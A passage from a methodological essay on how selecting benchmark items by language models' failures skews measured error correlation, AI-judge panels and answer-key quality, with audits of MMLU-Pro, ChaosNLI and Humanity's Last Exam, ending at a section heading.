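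An outside filter also changes how strongly agreement indicates a correct answer, though less severely than filtering on A does. Suppose the items are true-or-false claims, so that two wrong evaluators always give the same answer. With 20% hard items, A is right 78% of the time in the pool, and 82% of the time when B agrees. On the items C fails, A is right 25% of the time, and only 21% of the time when B agrees. This is the reverse case of Condorcet's theorem, in which evaluators are wrong more often than right and agreement makes an error more likely. With 1% hard items, B's agreement still raises A's accuracy on C's failures, from 82% to 86%, but in the pool it raises it from 94% to 99%.

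On the items C fails, the joint failure rate of A and B is the rate at which all three models fail in the pool, divided by C's own failure rate. In the 20% case, this is 14.6% / 22%, or 66%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* proves that accuracies and pairwise correlations do not determine how often three or more models all fail together. Two trios of models could therefore have the same accuracies and pairwise error correlations in the pool and still give different joint failure rates for A and B after filtering on C.

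The most doubtful assumption is that A and B fail independently on hard items. If they instead missed exactly the same 90% of the hard items, the filter that lowered their correlation from 0.67 to 0.57 would raise it from 0.78 to 0.95. The evidence on real models is mixed. Goel and colleagues found only a slight increase in similarity on harder questions in two multiple-choice tests, and concluded that difficulty did not explain why more capable models made more similar mistakes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a clearer effect in programs written by language models. The programs' failures coincided more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, than on ordinary ones, especially among programs from the same model. Filtering code tests with an outside model may well therefore raise the apparent overlap in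 a pool where the simple two-part calculation predicts a fall.

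## Whether published estimates of shared error rest on filtered items

When two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues measured this headline figure on MMLU, which no model had filtered. Their other leaderboard figure, 42%, comes from MMLU-Pro, which is partly filtered. Much of the evidence that more capable models make more similar mistakes also comes from MMLU-Pro. Kohli's finding that nine AI judges are worth about two votes rests mainly on items that people disagreed about.

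| Source | Compared models | Items | Selection of items | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 349 | 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro | 57% had survived a filter by eight models | Agreement when both wrong | 0.42 (chance 0.13) |
| Kim and colleagues | 71 | 14,042 questions from MMLU | No filter by models | Agreement when both wrong | 0.60 (chance 0.33) |
| Kim and colleagues | 20 | 450 pairings of a résumé with a job | No filter by models | Correlation of rating errors | About 0.65 |
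| Goel and colleagues | 130 | 11,828 questions from MMLU-Pro | As for MMLU-Pro above | CAPA | Rises with accuracy |
| Goel and colleagues | 130 | Big-Bench Hard | A collection of hard tasks | CAPA | Rises with accuracy |
| Kohli | 9 | 1,000 items each from MNLI and SNLI | Human disagreement | Error correlation | 0.39 and 0.35 |
| Kohli | 9 | 1,000 items from AlphaNLI | Answer options picked by a filter | Error correlation | 0.33 |

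Errors overlap more than chance predicts on every set for which the table gives a level, including the sets that no model filtered. Filtering alone therefore can't explain why models appear to share errors. It is harder to establish whether filtering has changed the size of particular figures, and for MMLU-Pro the answer depends on how it was built.

### How eight small models shaped MMLU-Pro

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-Pro* to replace MMLU because most of the leading models were scoring 86% to 87% on it. They ran eight small open models on MMLU's 13,937 questions: Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Yi-6B, the chat versions of all three, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They dropped a question as too easy if more than four of the eight answered it correctly, which removed 5,886 questions, or 42%. The share varied greatly by subject, with business losing 60% of its questions and mathematics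 only 16%.

Four of the eight filtering models belong to one family, Llama-2. A question was dropped only if at least five models answered it correctly, so any question that all four Llama-2 models missed stayed, even if the other four got it right. The filter therefore kept every mistake shared by all the Llama-2 models, but it could easily remove a question that only Mistral-7B or Gemma-7B missed.

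The builders then added questions that had never gone through the filter. Most came from a website of science and engineering problems, and the rest from two existing collections, TheoremQA and SciBench. GPT-4-Turbo wrote extra wrong options to bring each question from four options to ten. Human experts reviewed the result, helped by Gemini 1.5 Pro, which flagged options marked as wrong that might be right. Removing such options left 17% of the questions with fewer than ten.

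Of the 12,032 questions in the finished test, 6,810 come from MMLU and so survived the filter. The other 43% did not go through it. The share from MMLU again varies by subject, with all the questions in law, health, history and philosophy coming from MMLU but only 7% of those in engineering.

Published scores give little evidence that filtering MMLU-Pro's items penalized the models used as filters. When models answered directly, without reasoning step by step, Gemma-7B, which was a filter, trailed Llama-3-8B, which was not, by 0.6 points on MMLU and 4.5 points on MMLU-Pro. This is consistent with the penalty that Phang and colleagues found for filtering models, but GPT-4-Turbo's deficit to GPT-4o grew by about as much, from 0.5 to 5.1 points, and neither was a filter. MMLU-Pro seems to have widened gaps between models generally, as intended. Two pairs of models are too few to rule out a small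 penalty.

### Two figures for the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues' larger set is MMLU-Pro, although they never use that name. They describe it as questions from MMLU on the Open LLM Leaderboard 2, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. It has the same 12,032 questions, most with ten options, in the same number of subject categories, and Goel and colleagues took their MMLU-Pro results from the same leaderboard. The rate of agreement expected by chance also fits MMLU-Pro. Two models that pick at random among nine wrong options agree 11% of the time, and the questions with fewer options raise this to 12.7%.

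None of the eight filtering models is among the 349 that Kim and colleagues compared. They started from the 500 most accurate models on the leaderboard, where small models from 2023 had little chance of appearing. The 349 do include some later relatives of the filtering models, including Yi-1.5, Gemma 2 and many models built on Llama 3. The filter is therefore close to an outside one, which can raise or lower how often two models agree when both are wrong. Five of the eight are among the 71 models compared on MMLU, but this causes no filtering bias because nobody had used them to filter that set.

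The difference between 60% agreement on MMLU and 42% on MMLU-Pro can't be read as the effect of removing easy questions, because the number of answer options also changed. MMLU-Pro shows more shared error than MMLU when agreement is divided by its chance level (3.3 versus 1.8), but less when the excess over chance is expressed as a fraction of the largest possible excess (0.34 versus 0.40). Neither adjustment is obviously the right one.

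The effect of extra options on agreement depends on how believable they are. Suppose that among models that miss a four-option question, 70% choose one wrong option, 20% another and 10% the last. Two of these models, choosing independently, agree 54% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo then adds six wrong options. If no model chooses them, agreement stays at 54%. If each of the six attracts 5% of the wrong answers, drawn proportionally from the original three, agreement drops to 28%. The chance level falls from 33% to 11% in both cases, so no adjustment based on the number of options alone can be correct for both.

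The models also differ. The 71 on MMLU come from 15 companies, while many of the 349 are versions of the same few base models that hobbyists and small firms have trained further. This overlap raises the average, though apparently not by much. In a regression that allows for company, architecture, size and accuracy, Kim and colleagues estimate about 40% for an average pair that shares neither company nor architecture.

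A cleaner test would compare the MMLU-Pro questions that survived the filter with those added later, using the same models for both. Kim and colleagues do not report this comparison. It would still be confounded, because the two groups differ in subject and GPT-4-Turbo wrote a larger share of the wrong options for the added questions.

The unfiltered set, MMLU, is enough to support Kim and colleagues' basic finding. On it, 97.5% of all pairs agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would produce, compared with every pair on MMLU-Pro. Random choice is a weak baseline because wrong options are seldom equally tempting, but that is a less plausible explanation for some individual pairs. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the MMLU questions they both missed, which were about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated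 connection between the two models, but tempting options could hardly produce such a match without some common origin.

In their third set, which isn't multiple choice, twenty models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions from 1 to 10, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairings themselves. A model's error is its rating minus the human one. For an average pair of models from different companies, these errors correlate at about 0.65. The researchers had grouped résumés and jobs by topic and sampled from matching groups, so no model's failures determined which pairings were included.

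The résumé figure has a different weakness, because every model's measured error includes the error of the same human rater. If a person rates a good candidate two points too low, all twenty models appear two points too generous. If the human ratings were as noisy as each model's, and the models' own errors were independent, two models' measured errors would still correlate at 0.5. The result agrees with the others in direction, but its size is weak evidence of how much error the models share.

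### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models from the same leaderboard into five brackets by accuracy. For each model, they averaged its CAPA with the models in its bracket that came from other developers. Excluding models from the same developer prevents a company's near-copies from inflating the result. Similarity rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard. Big-Bench Hard is itself a selection of difficult tasks, so it can't serve as an unfiltered comparison.

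Six of MMLU-Pro's eight filtering models, all but the two versions of Yi-6B, are among the 130. Selecting questions by how many of a group answered correctly tends to lower the error correlation within that group, as selection on a total score did in the Belgian admissions data. The six are small, older models that probably fall in the lower brackets, so if the filter made their errors look less alike, the rise towards the upper brackets would look steeper than it is. However, six models out of 130 can't have much influence on the overall pattern, and they answered the questions again, with more options than when they served as filters.

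Goel and colleagues also plotted the trend separately for each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects and found a rise in all of them. Every law question had been through the filter, but only one in fourteen engineering questions had, so the filter can hardly have created the trend in engineering. The subject plots establish only the direction of the trend, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote wrong options for both subjects, but the plots are good evidence that filtering does not explain the rise.

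Kim and colleagues provide a second check, on MMLU itself. Their regression predicts that if two models are both one standard deviation more accurate than average, the share of their joint errors on which they agree will be about 14 percentage points higher than for an average pair. On MMLU-Pro, the increase is about 5 points. The sizes aren't comparable, because a standard deviation covers a different range of accuracy in each group of models, but agreement rises with accuracy in both. In the résumé ratings, models closer to the human ratings also had more strongly correlated errors.

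The link between capability and similar mistakes thus appears on items that were not filtered using any model, but its cause is less clear. More capable models make fewer errors, and their remaining errors may be concentrated on questions with an unusually tempting wrong option or a mistaken answer key. Two highly capable models would then agree on those errors even if they otherwise had little in common.

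Goel and colleagues based their conclusion that difficulty does not explain the trend on a test of a similar idea. They defined a question's difficulty as the share of models that missed it, grouped questions of similar difficulty, and found that the average CAPA barely differed between groups.

Their conclusion goes further than the test supports. The averages combine models of all capability levels, so they don't show whether better models are still more alike when the questions are equally hard. Grouping questions by how many models missed them is another selection on a sum, which tends to weaken the correlations within each group. The test does show that similar mistakes aren't confined to the hardest questions, so a filter that only made MMLU-Pro harder probably wouldn't change CAPA dramatically.

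The rise is steeper in models trained to follow instructions than in base models, which have not had this training, so instruction training may explain part of it. In one comparison of similarly accurate models, the CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the instruction-trained ones. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar instruction data.

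### Consequences for judging and training

The same paper uses MMLU-Pro to test whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges used only their own knowledge to mark free-form answers from 39 models as right or wrong. The answers were to 8,707 questions that make sense without their multiple-choice options. The judges' marks correlated with the models' similarity to the judge at 0.84 on average. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, which was scored against an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%. After an adjustment for the accuracy of the models being marked, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

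Kim and colleagues found something similar on unfiltered MMLU. They used one model's answers as the key for scoring the others. Each judge overrated weaker models, particularly those from its own company, because wrong answers that matched its own counted as correct. It underrated stronger models because their correct answers counted as wrong whenever it had missed the question. The pattern also appeared on MMLU-Pro, so the inflated scores for similar models don't depend on the filter either.

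Another experiment by Goel and colleagues shows how much the items themselves matter. They trained three larger models on labels from four smaller ones, across 15 language tasks, to find out when a strong student learns most from a weaker teacher. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes were less similar to their teachers' mistakes. But this similarity depended mostly on the task, and hardly varied between the twelve pairs of models within a given task.

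At least one of the 15 tasks, the second round of Adversarial NLI, was filtered, but against RoBERTa, which is not among the compared models. The researchers also tried HellaSwag but left it out because many models scored below 60% on a version where guessing gives 50%. A difference between MMLU and MMLU-Pro would be unsurprising even without filtering, so it would not by itself be evidence of bias.

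### Nine judges and disputed items

Kohli tested a panel of nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Their errors on MNLI items had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Its majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On SNLI, the panel was equivalent to 2.35 independent judges, and its majority vote was right on 77.7% of the items, compared with 84.2% for the best single model.

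The items come from ChaosNLI, a collection built to study disagreement between people. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, gathered 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. They took items from SNLI and MNLI only if the original five annotators had split three to two, or three to one to one. About 15% of each development set met this condition, which did not depend on any model's answers.

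Selecting items by human disagreement isn't neutral, however. When Nie, Zhou and Bansal tested BERT, RoBERTa and four other models, the models were almost perfectly accurate on items that people agreed about and did little better than guessing on those with the most disagreement. Most of the models' shared errors fell on the disputed items. For one of these, annotators had to decide whether a description of a person gliding with a huge parachute implies that the person is falling to safety, and they split fifty to fifty. If nine judges all lean the same way on such an item, they may be counted as sharing an error, although half the annotators would agree with them.

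Kohli's figures therefore describe judges working on difficult, often ambiguous material. Three of his checks suggest that ambiguity doesn't explain most of the overlap.

On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 of the 100 annotators agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges, which implies an error correlation of about 0.30. These items were fairly clear to the 100 annotators, but they are not typical easy items because each had divided its original five annotators.

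Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. This preserves each judge's error rate and any overlap due to human disagreement, but removes other links between the judges' errors. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

For a human comparison, Kohli drew ten labels for each item from the 100 that people had given. Such a panel was equivalent to 5.8 independent judges on MNLI and 4.8 on SNLI. The corresponding error correlations are 0.08 and 0.12, far smaller than the models'. This method treats annotators as interchangeable, so it removes the effect of any habits that particular people share and leaves mainly the overlap in errors that comes from the items.

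None of these checks covers items that are hard for models and easy for people. Human disagreement correlated only weakly with disagreement within the panel (rank correlation 0.30), so it is an imperfect guide to which items are hard for models. On the MNLI items that all nine judges missed, about half of the wrong answers were "contradiction", a label that was correct for only 16.5% of all the items. This suggests that the judges may all tend to overuse that label, which would produce shared errors that no measure of human difficulty could predict.

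All nine judges missed 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, so by the argument in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, no method of choosing among their answers could exceed 94.9% accuracy. They agreed on the same wrong label for 29 of those items and were divided between two wrong labels on the other 22. The judges were unanimous on 319 items in total, so a supervisor who trusted only unanimous verdicts would have been wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli calculates that the figure would have been about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. Like the 37% from Gorbett and colleagues, the 9.1% depends on the mix of items.

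### AlphaNLI: the filtered part of ChaosNLI

AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations for the events in a short story is more likely. In one item, Jenny leaves a window slightly open when she goes to work and returns to find her house a mess. The options are that a thief pulled the window open or that her husband came home and closed it. Unlike the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI, the AlphaNLI part contains the full development set of 1,532 items, with no selection for human disagreement.

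It did go through an adversarial filter, though. Crowd workers wrote several plausible and implausible explanations for each story, and the filter kept one pair that was hard to tell apart, as *Embarrassingly Simple Performance Prediction for Abductive Natural Language Inference* (2022) and *Lost in Inference* (2024) both describe. As with SWAG, the filter changed the options and kept the underlying stories.

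The dataset's original paper, *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), reports experiments with BERT and OpenAI's first GPT as filtering models. Before filtering, BERT scored 88% and GPT 80%, and each did much worse when the other was the filter. When BERT was the filter, a more powerful version of BERT lost much of its lead over a simpler version. The paper concluded that filtering disproportionately lowers the score of the model used as the filter. Phang and colleagues tested this idea with 18 models two years later.

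This old filter probably matters little for Kohli's panel. BERT and the first GPT are many generations behind the nine judges, whose majority vote was right on 88.7% of the filtered items, about what BERT had scored before filtering. The judges' error correlation was 0.33, the lowest on any of the three parts, and the panel was equivalent to 2.48 independent judges. The lower correlation can't be attributed to the filter, because AlphaNLI also differs from the other two parts in its task, its number of options and its share of disputed items. On all three parts, the panel was equivalent to between two and two and a half independent judges, whether the items had been narrowed by human disagreement, by a model or by neither.

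Kohli obtained a similar result on RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two replies, where the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent ones. Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the amount of randomness in the replies made almost no difference on MNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their error correlation to 0.46.

### Models from the same company

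Filtering could also affect comparisons between related and unrelated models, particularly if items are kept because one model family gets them wrong. Kim and colleagues found that on MMLU-Pro, when two models were both wrong, coming from the same company raised their rate of agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by another 7.6. The company effect was only 2.2 points on unfiltered MMLU and too small to distinguish from zero for the résumé ratings.

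The company effect may be larger on MMLU-Pro because the leaderboard contains many close variants of the same model, sometimes published by one developer within weeks of each other. The filter, which included four Llama-2 models, could also explain the difference, though less simply. The two company effects also aren't quite comparable, because the regression for MMLU lacks information on architecture, which many of the companies keep secret. The published figures don't separate these explanations, but there is a family effect whichever is right, since it appears on MMLU as well.

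Kohli's results suggest that belonging to the same family adds little to the error correlation that unrelated models already have. On MNLI, the correlation was only 0.05 higher for judges from the same family than for judges from different families, and the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On RewardBench, the family difference was larger, at 0.11. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel went from being equivalent to 2.18 independent judges on MNLI to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

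## Wrong and disputed answer keys among the surviving items

Accuracy scores and measures of shared error both treat the answer key as correct. When the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as having failed, so a filter that collects failures keeps the question. The filtering model's record looks the same whether the model or the key was wrong. A low score on a filtered set may therefore reflect errors in the models or in the test, and the share due to each changes as models improve.

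### How a filter collects wrong keys

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidate items have a wrong key, and that the filtering model misses 10% of the other 980, or 98 items. If the model never gives the incorrect answer listed in a faulty key, all 20 faulty items survive along with the 98 real failures. The share of faulty items then rises from 2% of the candidate pool to 17% of the filtered set (20 of 118).

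A better filtering model makes the problem worse, because it removes more of the sound items and none of the faulty ones.

| Sound items the filtering model misses | Sound items kept | Faulty items kept | Faulty share of the filtered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 490 | 20 | 4% |
| 30% | 294 | 20 | 6% |
| 10% | 98 | 20 | 17% |
| 1% | 10 | 20 | 67% |

Requiring every model in a panel to be marked wrong on an item has a similar effect, since fewer sound items meet that condition. On Humanity's Last Exam, fewer than a fifth of attempted submissions passed this filter. If 3% of the attempted submissions were faulty and every faulty one passed, about 16% of the questions that reached human reviewers would have been faulty.

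Wrong keys also make agreement on the true answer look like shared error. Suppose two models, A and B, each know the true answer to 90% of the items, their errors are independent, and neither ever matches a wrong key. On about 16 of the 20 faulty items, both give the true answer and are scored as choosing the same wrong one. Their error correlation in the full pool is then 0.15 instead of zero. If an equally accurate and independent third model filters the pool, the correlation between A and B rises to 0.60 on the surviving items. With four options per item and wrong answers spread at random, A and B give the same "wrong" answer on 79% of the surviving items that both are scored as missing. A researcher would naturally take these figures as evidence of a common blind spot, although the models' real errors are unrelated.

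Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) report what may be a real case in *From Small to Large*. They compared twelve models on 3,076 questions from four medical tests, and all twelve missed 107 of them. An AI auditor judged the answer key doubtful for 65 of the 107, but for none of a sample of 60 questions that all twelve had answered correctly. In 45 cases, the auditor gave the same "wrong" answer that the models shared.

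If the auditor is right, many of the most widely shared errors in this comparison were cases where the models converged on the correct answer and the key was wrong. Only clinicians could settle whether it is right, because an AI auditor may make the same mistakes as the models it is checking. It would then agree with them even where the key was correct, and it would still find nothing wrong with the 60 comparison questions, where the key and the models agree.

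### Mislabelled, ambiguous or merely difficult

Disagreement between human annotators is one sign of an unreliable key. Phang and colleagues used the five original labels on each MNLI and SNLI item to examine the items their filters kept. The stronger the filtering model, the less the annotators agreed about the surviving items. Agreement was high on the items removed in the first round, whichever model did the filtering. Stronger models did not consistently leave fewer items on these two datasets, so the number of survivors does not fully explain the pattern. Phang and colleagues add that filtering with several models together would not solve the problem, since filtering with any of them disproportionately kept disputed items.

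They could not tell whether the surviving items were mislabelled, ambiguous, or just difficult enough for a careless annotator to get wrong. Each possibility affects a test differently, as some questions from Humanity's Last Exam show.

A question is mislabelled if its answer key is wrong. In speculative decoding, a fast model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each piece. One question asked how much of the draft would be accepted if the same model played both roles. The keyed answer was "less than all of it", because graphics chips can produce slightly different numbers in the two roles. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed the answer to "all of it", which is what the theory predicts. An engineer who had run the check might defend the old key, so even this correction depends on how one reads the question.

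An ambiguous question has more than one defensible answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about metal fatigue that requires the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key uses ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model that picks it has not made a physics error.

When a question is difficult but its answer key is correct, a model's failure on it is real. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol four attempts at a question asking for the sum of three symmetry factors, numbers used in particle physics. Each time, it correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128 but added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves. A test builder who deleted this question along with the faulty ones would lose evidence of a repeatable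 weakness.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) also describes grading errors, in which the question and key are sound but the scoring program rejects a correct answer. A filter keeps these items too. Ansari and colleagues found one on PHYBench, a physics test, where the key gave the tension in a rope as √6P/18 and the model answered P/(3√6). The two expressions are equal, but the program scored the answer as zero.

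### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, published the best-known audit in July 2025. It combined human review with AI analysis and concluded that about 29% of the test's chemistry and biology questions had answers that were incorrect or misleading according to published research, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions. According to the article, the test's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

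The organisers' estimates are lower than FutureHouse's 29%. Phan and colleagues estimated a 15.4% rate of expert disagreement from audits of 200 questions. For biology, chemistry and health, they found about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count against a question. Some of the gap may therefore come from how many experts have to object. The organisers also offered rewards for reporting errors, had students audit questions, and announced HLE-Rolling, a version they intend to keep revising.

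Yeadon and colleagues reviewed physics questions for a study of AI monitoring and kept 99 that were text-only, needed several steps of reasoning and had an exact answer. The reference answer was wrong or unphysical for 16 of these, and they reported the errors to the organisers. Of the 90 questions set aside for the main study, they dropped 11 because they were ill-posed or had several defensible answers, and they used corrected keys for another 14. In total, 25 of the 90 (28%) had some defect. They had not selected questions by whether a model failed them, so this is a reasonable estimate for questions of this type, though not for the whole test.

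Ansari and colleagues instead started from a model's failures. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of 202 text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and physics PhD students reviewed the 98 that it failed every time. In effect, the reviewers examined a set filtered against GPT-5.6 Sol. The table also gives results for samples from three tests that draw on existing exercises and exams. The model again had up to five attempts on PHYBench, and it had one on the other two.

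| Test | Questions attempted | Failed and reviewed | Faulty question or key | Grading error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, 88% of the questions that survived this filter were faulty. In the pool of 202 questions, at least 43% were faulty, and the share may be higher because nobody audited the questions the model had passed. Yeadon and colleagues found a lower share, 28%, but they had already removed questions that did not need several steps of reasoning and may have applied a narrower standard.

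The reviewers' judgments are open to some doubt. Before deciding, they saw the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review, and either could have influenced them. Two people reviewed 84 of the 98 questions and disagreed about 24, which a third reviewer settled. In 13 of the disagreements, one reviewer found the test at fault and the other found the model at fault. Even if the model was at fault in all 13, the test would still be at fault in at least 73 of the 98 questions. A question counted as faulty even if the model had also made a mistake, so the 86 faulty questions can't all be counted as correct answers by the model.

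The audit shows whether failures on the surviving items come from the model or from faulty questions, but only for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model can answer most of the sound physics questions, so its remaining failures are mainly on faulty ones. The models that originally filtered Humanity's Last Exam failed more than 90% of it, so if between 15% and 30% of the questions are faulty, most of those failures were still real. As models improve, faulty questions can therefore account for a larger share of their failures.

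### Corrected scores

When Ansari and colleagues dropped the 86 faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average accuracy on the physics part rose from 47% to 79%. This rise is not separate evidence that the questions were faulty, because dropping any 86 questions that a model always fails would raise a score of 47% to 82%.

Auditing only one model's failures can also favour that model. A faulty question that GPT-5.6 Sol passed stays in the test, where it can still lower the other models' scores. Before the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.3. Afterward, it led by 3.0 and 13.8. If all three models had failed all 86 dropped questions, the leads would have grown only to about 0.4 and 11 points. The rest of the increase could be chance, but this bias would also widen the leads.

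The results for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions in condensed matter theory, are more convincing. Experts reviewed every question, whether or not a model had failed it. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61% to 87% under the same grading method, and almost none of that increase can come from dropping one question.

Zhai and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, confirming 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong keys, because in some only the worked solution was wrong, which doesn't affect scores. On the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, models scored between 30 and 40 percentage points higher after the revision. GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%. On the full text-only set, the gains were about 8 to 12 points, and the models' ranking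 didn't change.

Those gains may be somewhat too large. Zhai and colleagues used answers from several leading models as evidence when checking questions, which could have biased some of the new keys toward answers the models already tended to give, although experts made the final decisions. The team works at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, but the Qwen model with published results on the changed questions gained about as much as the others.

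Reviews like these take a lot of expert time, so researchers also look for statistical signs of a bad key. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, uses a method from educational testing that estimates item difficulty and test-taker ability from the same results. Of the items the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of those it did not flag. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* uses correlations between results on different items to choose 50 items for experts to review.

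Strict filtering removes much of the information these methods need. If every model fails an item, its results can't correlate with those on any other item, and an item response theory analysis will show only that the item is very hard. The methods should work better on the full candidate pool, before filtering.

Land also found that one reward model (a model that scores other models' replies during training) agreed with 78% of the labels Land's method had detected as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on the test or been tuned too closely to it. A filter based on such a model would remove many faulty items, but only because the model had learned the errors in the key.

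### Scoring against the spread of human answers

Phang and colleagues think builders can keep disputed items. People sometimes disagree because a sentence can be read in different ways, as with the parachute item from ChaosNLI. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such items and testing whether a model can predict how people's answers divide.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 people say that a second sentence follows from the first, 30 say that it neither follows nor contradicts it, and 10 say that it contradicts it. Model A puts all its probability on "follows". Model B puts 45% on "follows", 50% on "neither" and 5% on "contradicts". Ordinary scoring marks A right and B wrong. But matching the human answers would require moving 40 percentage points of A's probability to other labels, and only 20 of B's. A filter that keeps items where B's top answer is marked wrong would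 keep this one, even though B's probabilities are closer to the human answers than A's.

This kind of scoring needs many more labels per item than most datasets have. If people are evenly split between two answers, the share measured from five labels has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 5 for 100 labels. The models also have to supply probabilities, or answer each item enough times that their probabilities can be estimated. Annotators have to be careful, because disagreement caused by slips looks much like disagreement caused by ambiguity.

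The approach suits questions about how people understand language, but not most of Humanity's Last Exam, where a majority of experts can be wrong about a calculation and the remedy for a wrong key is to correct it.

Using the spread of human answers to measure shared error has the same problem as Kim and colleagues' résumé ratings, in which every model was compared with the same human rater. One way to avoid this is to split each item's labels at random and compare one evaluator with the first half and the other with the second.

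## Designs that limit the filter's influence

Bowman and Dahl would not let a model choose test items at all, while the builders of filtered sets see little harm in it. A middle position is that hard items can support fair comparisons if the builders record how they selected them and the analysis accounts for that selection. Phang and colleagues come close to this view, regarding filtering with models as a workable way to build tests if researchers watch its side effects. Each design below addresses a different part of the problem, and a careful study would combine several.

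### Keeping the filtering model out of the comparison

The simplest design filters the candidate pool with a model that is not being compared. A study that compares A and B, for example, filters with a third model, C, and reports no score for C, so the test is not made from A's or B's own failures.

The comparison also has to exclude C's close relatives. In the experiments by Phang and colleagues, sharing a pretrained base model with the filter was enough to produce the penalty, so at a minimum the comparison should exclude any model built on the filter's base. It is harder to decide whether to exclude every model from the same company, because companies rarely publish what their models have in common.

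Baldini, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Keeping Up with the Language Models*, held out a model for this reason. They extended BBNLI, a test for social bias that pairs a factual sentence with a generalisation about a group, such as the claim that women are less suited to programming. The correct answer is always that the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. They used a language model to generate new wordings and kept those on which at least one of three filtering models made an error. They left a fourth model, ALBERT, out of the filtering to see whether the items would also be hard for it. People then checked the wordings, and the team added a counterpart to each item with the groups swapped. The accuracies below, in per cent, follow from the error rates they report.

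| | Original BBNLI | Extended and filtered |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT (held out) | 95.7 | 68.9 |
| RoBERTa (filter) | 97.4 | 67.3 |
| BART (filter) | 96.4 | 60.2 |
| ELECTRA (filter) | 91.8 | 33.8 |

ALBERT lost 27 points on items it was not used to select, so most of the difficulty carried over to it. But it rose from third place to first, overtaking two of the models used as filters. The new wordings may explain part of that rise, and only scores on the wordings before filtering could separate the effect of rewording from the effect of filtering. Still, a penalty on the filtering models would produce this kind of reversal, so a ranking of all four models on this set would be hard to trust.

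Even when the model used as the filter is excluded from the comparison, filtering changes the mix of easy and hard items, which increases joint failure rates and can raise or lower error correlation. Excluding that model also has a practical drawback, because the strongest model usually makes the most effective filter and is also the one people most want to see scored.

### Rotating the filter

A study can keep every model in the comparison by using each one in turn as the filter. With five models, A to E, there are five filtered sets and ten pairs to compare. The researchers score each pair only on the three sets that neither model filtered, so they compare A and B on the sets filtered by C, D and E. If A and E are related, the researchers also drop E's set when they compare A with B, C or D, and A's set when they compare E with those three.

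The drawback is that different pairs now answer different items. In the earlier example with 20% hard items, two models have an error correlation of 0.57 on the items failed by a third model with the same error rates. On the items failed by a weaker model, which misses 30% of the easy items instead of 5%, the correlation is 0.73, because those items are more evenly split between easy and hard. Two pairs that behave identically could therefore have correlations that differ by 0.16 only because their filters were different.

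Averaging over filters reduces this difference but does not remove it. A better comparison uses only the filters that both pairs share. With five unrelated models, any two pairs share at least one. For example, A–B and C–D can both be scored on E's failures, while A–B and A–C can both be scored on D's failures and on E's.

### Filtering with a varied panel

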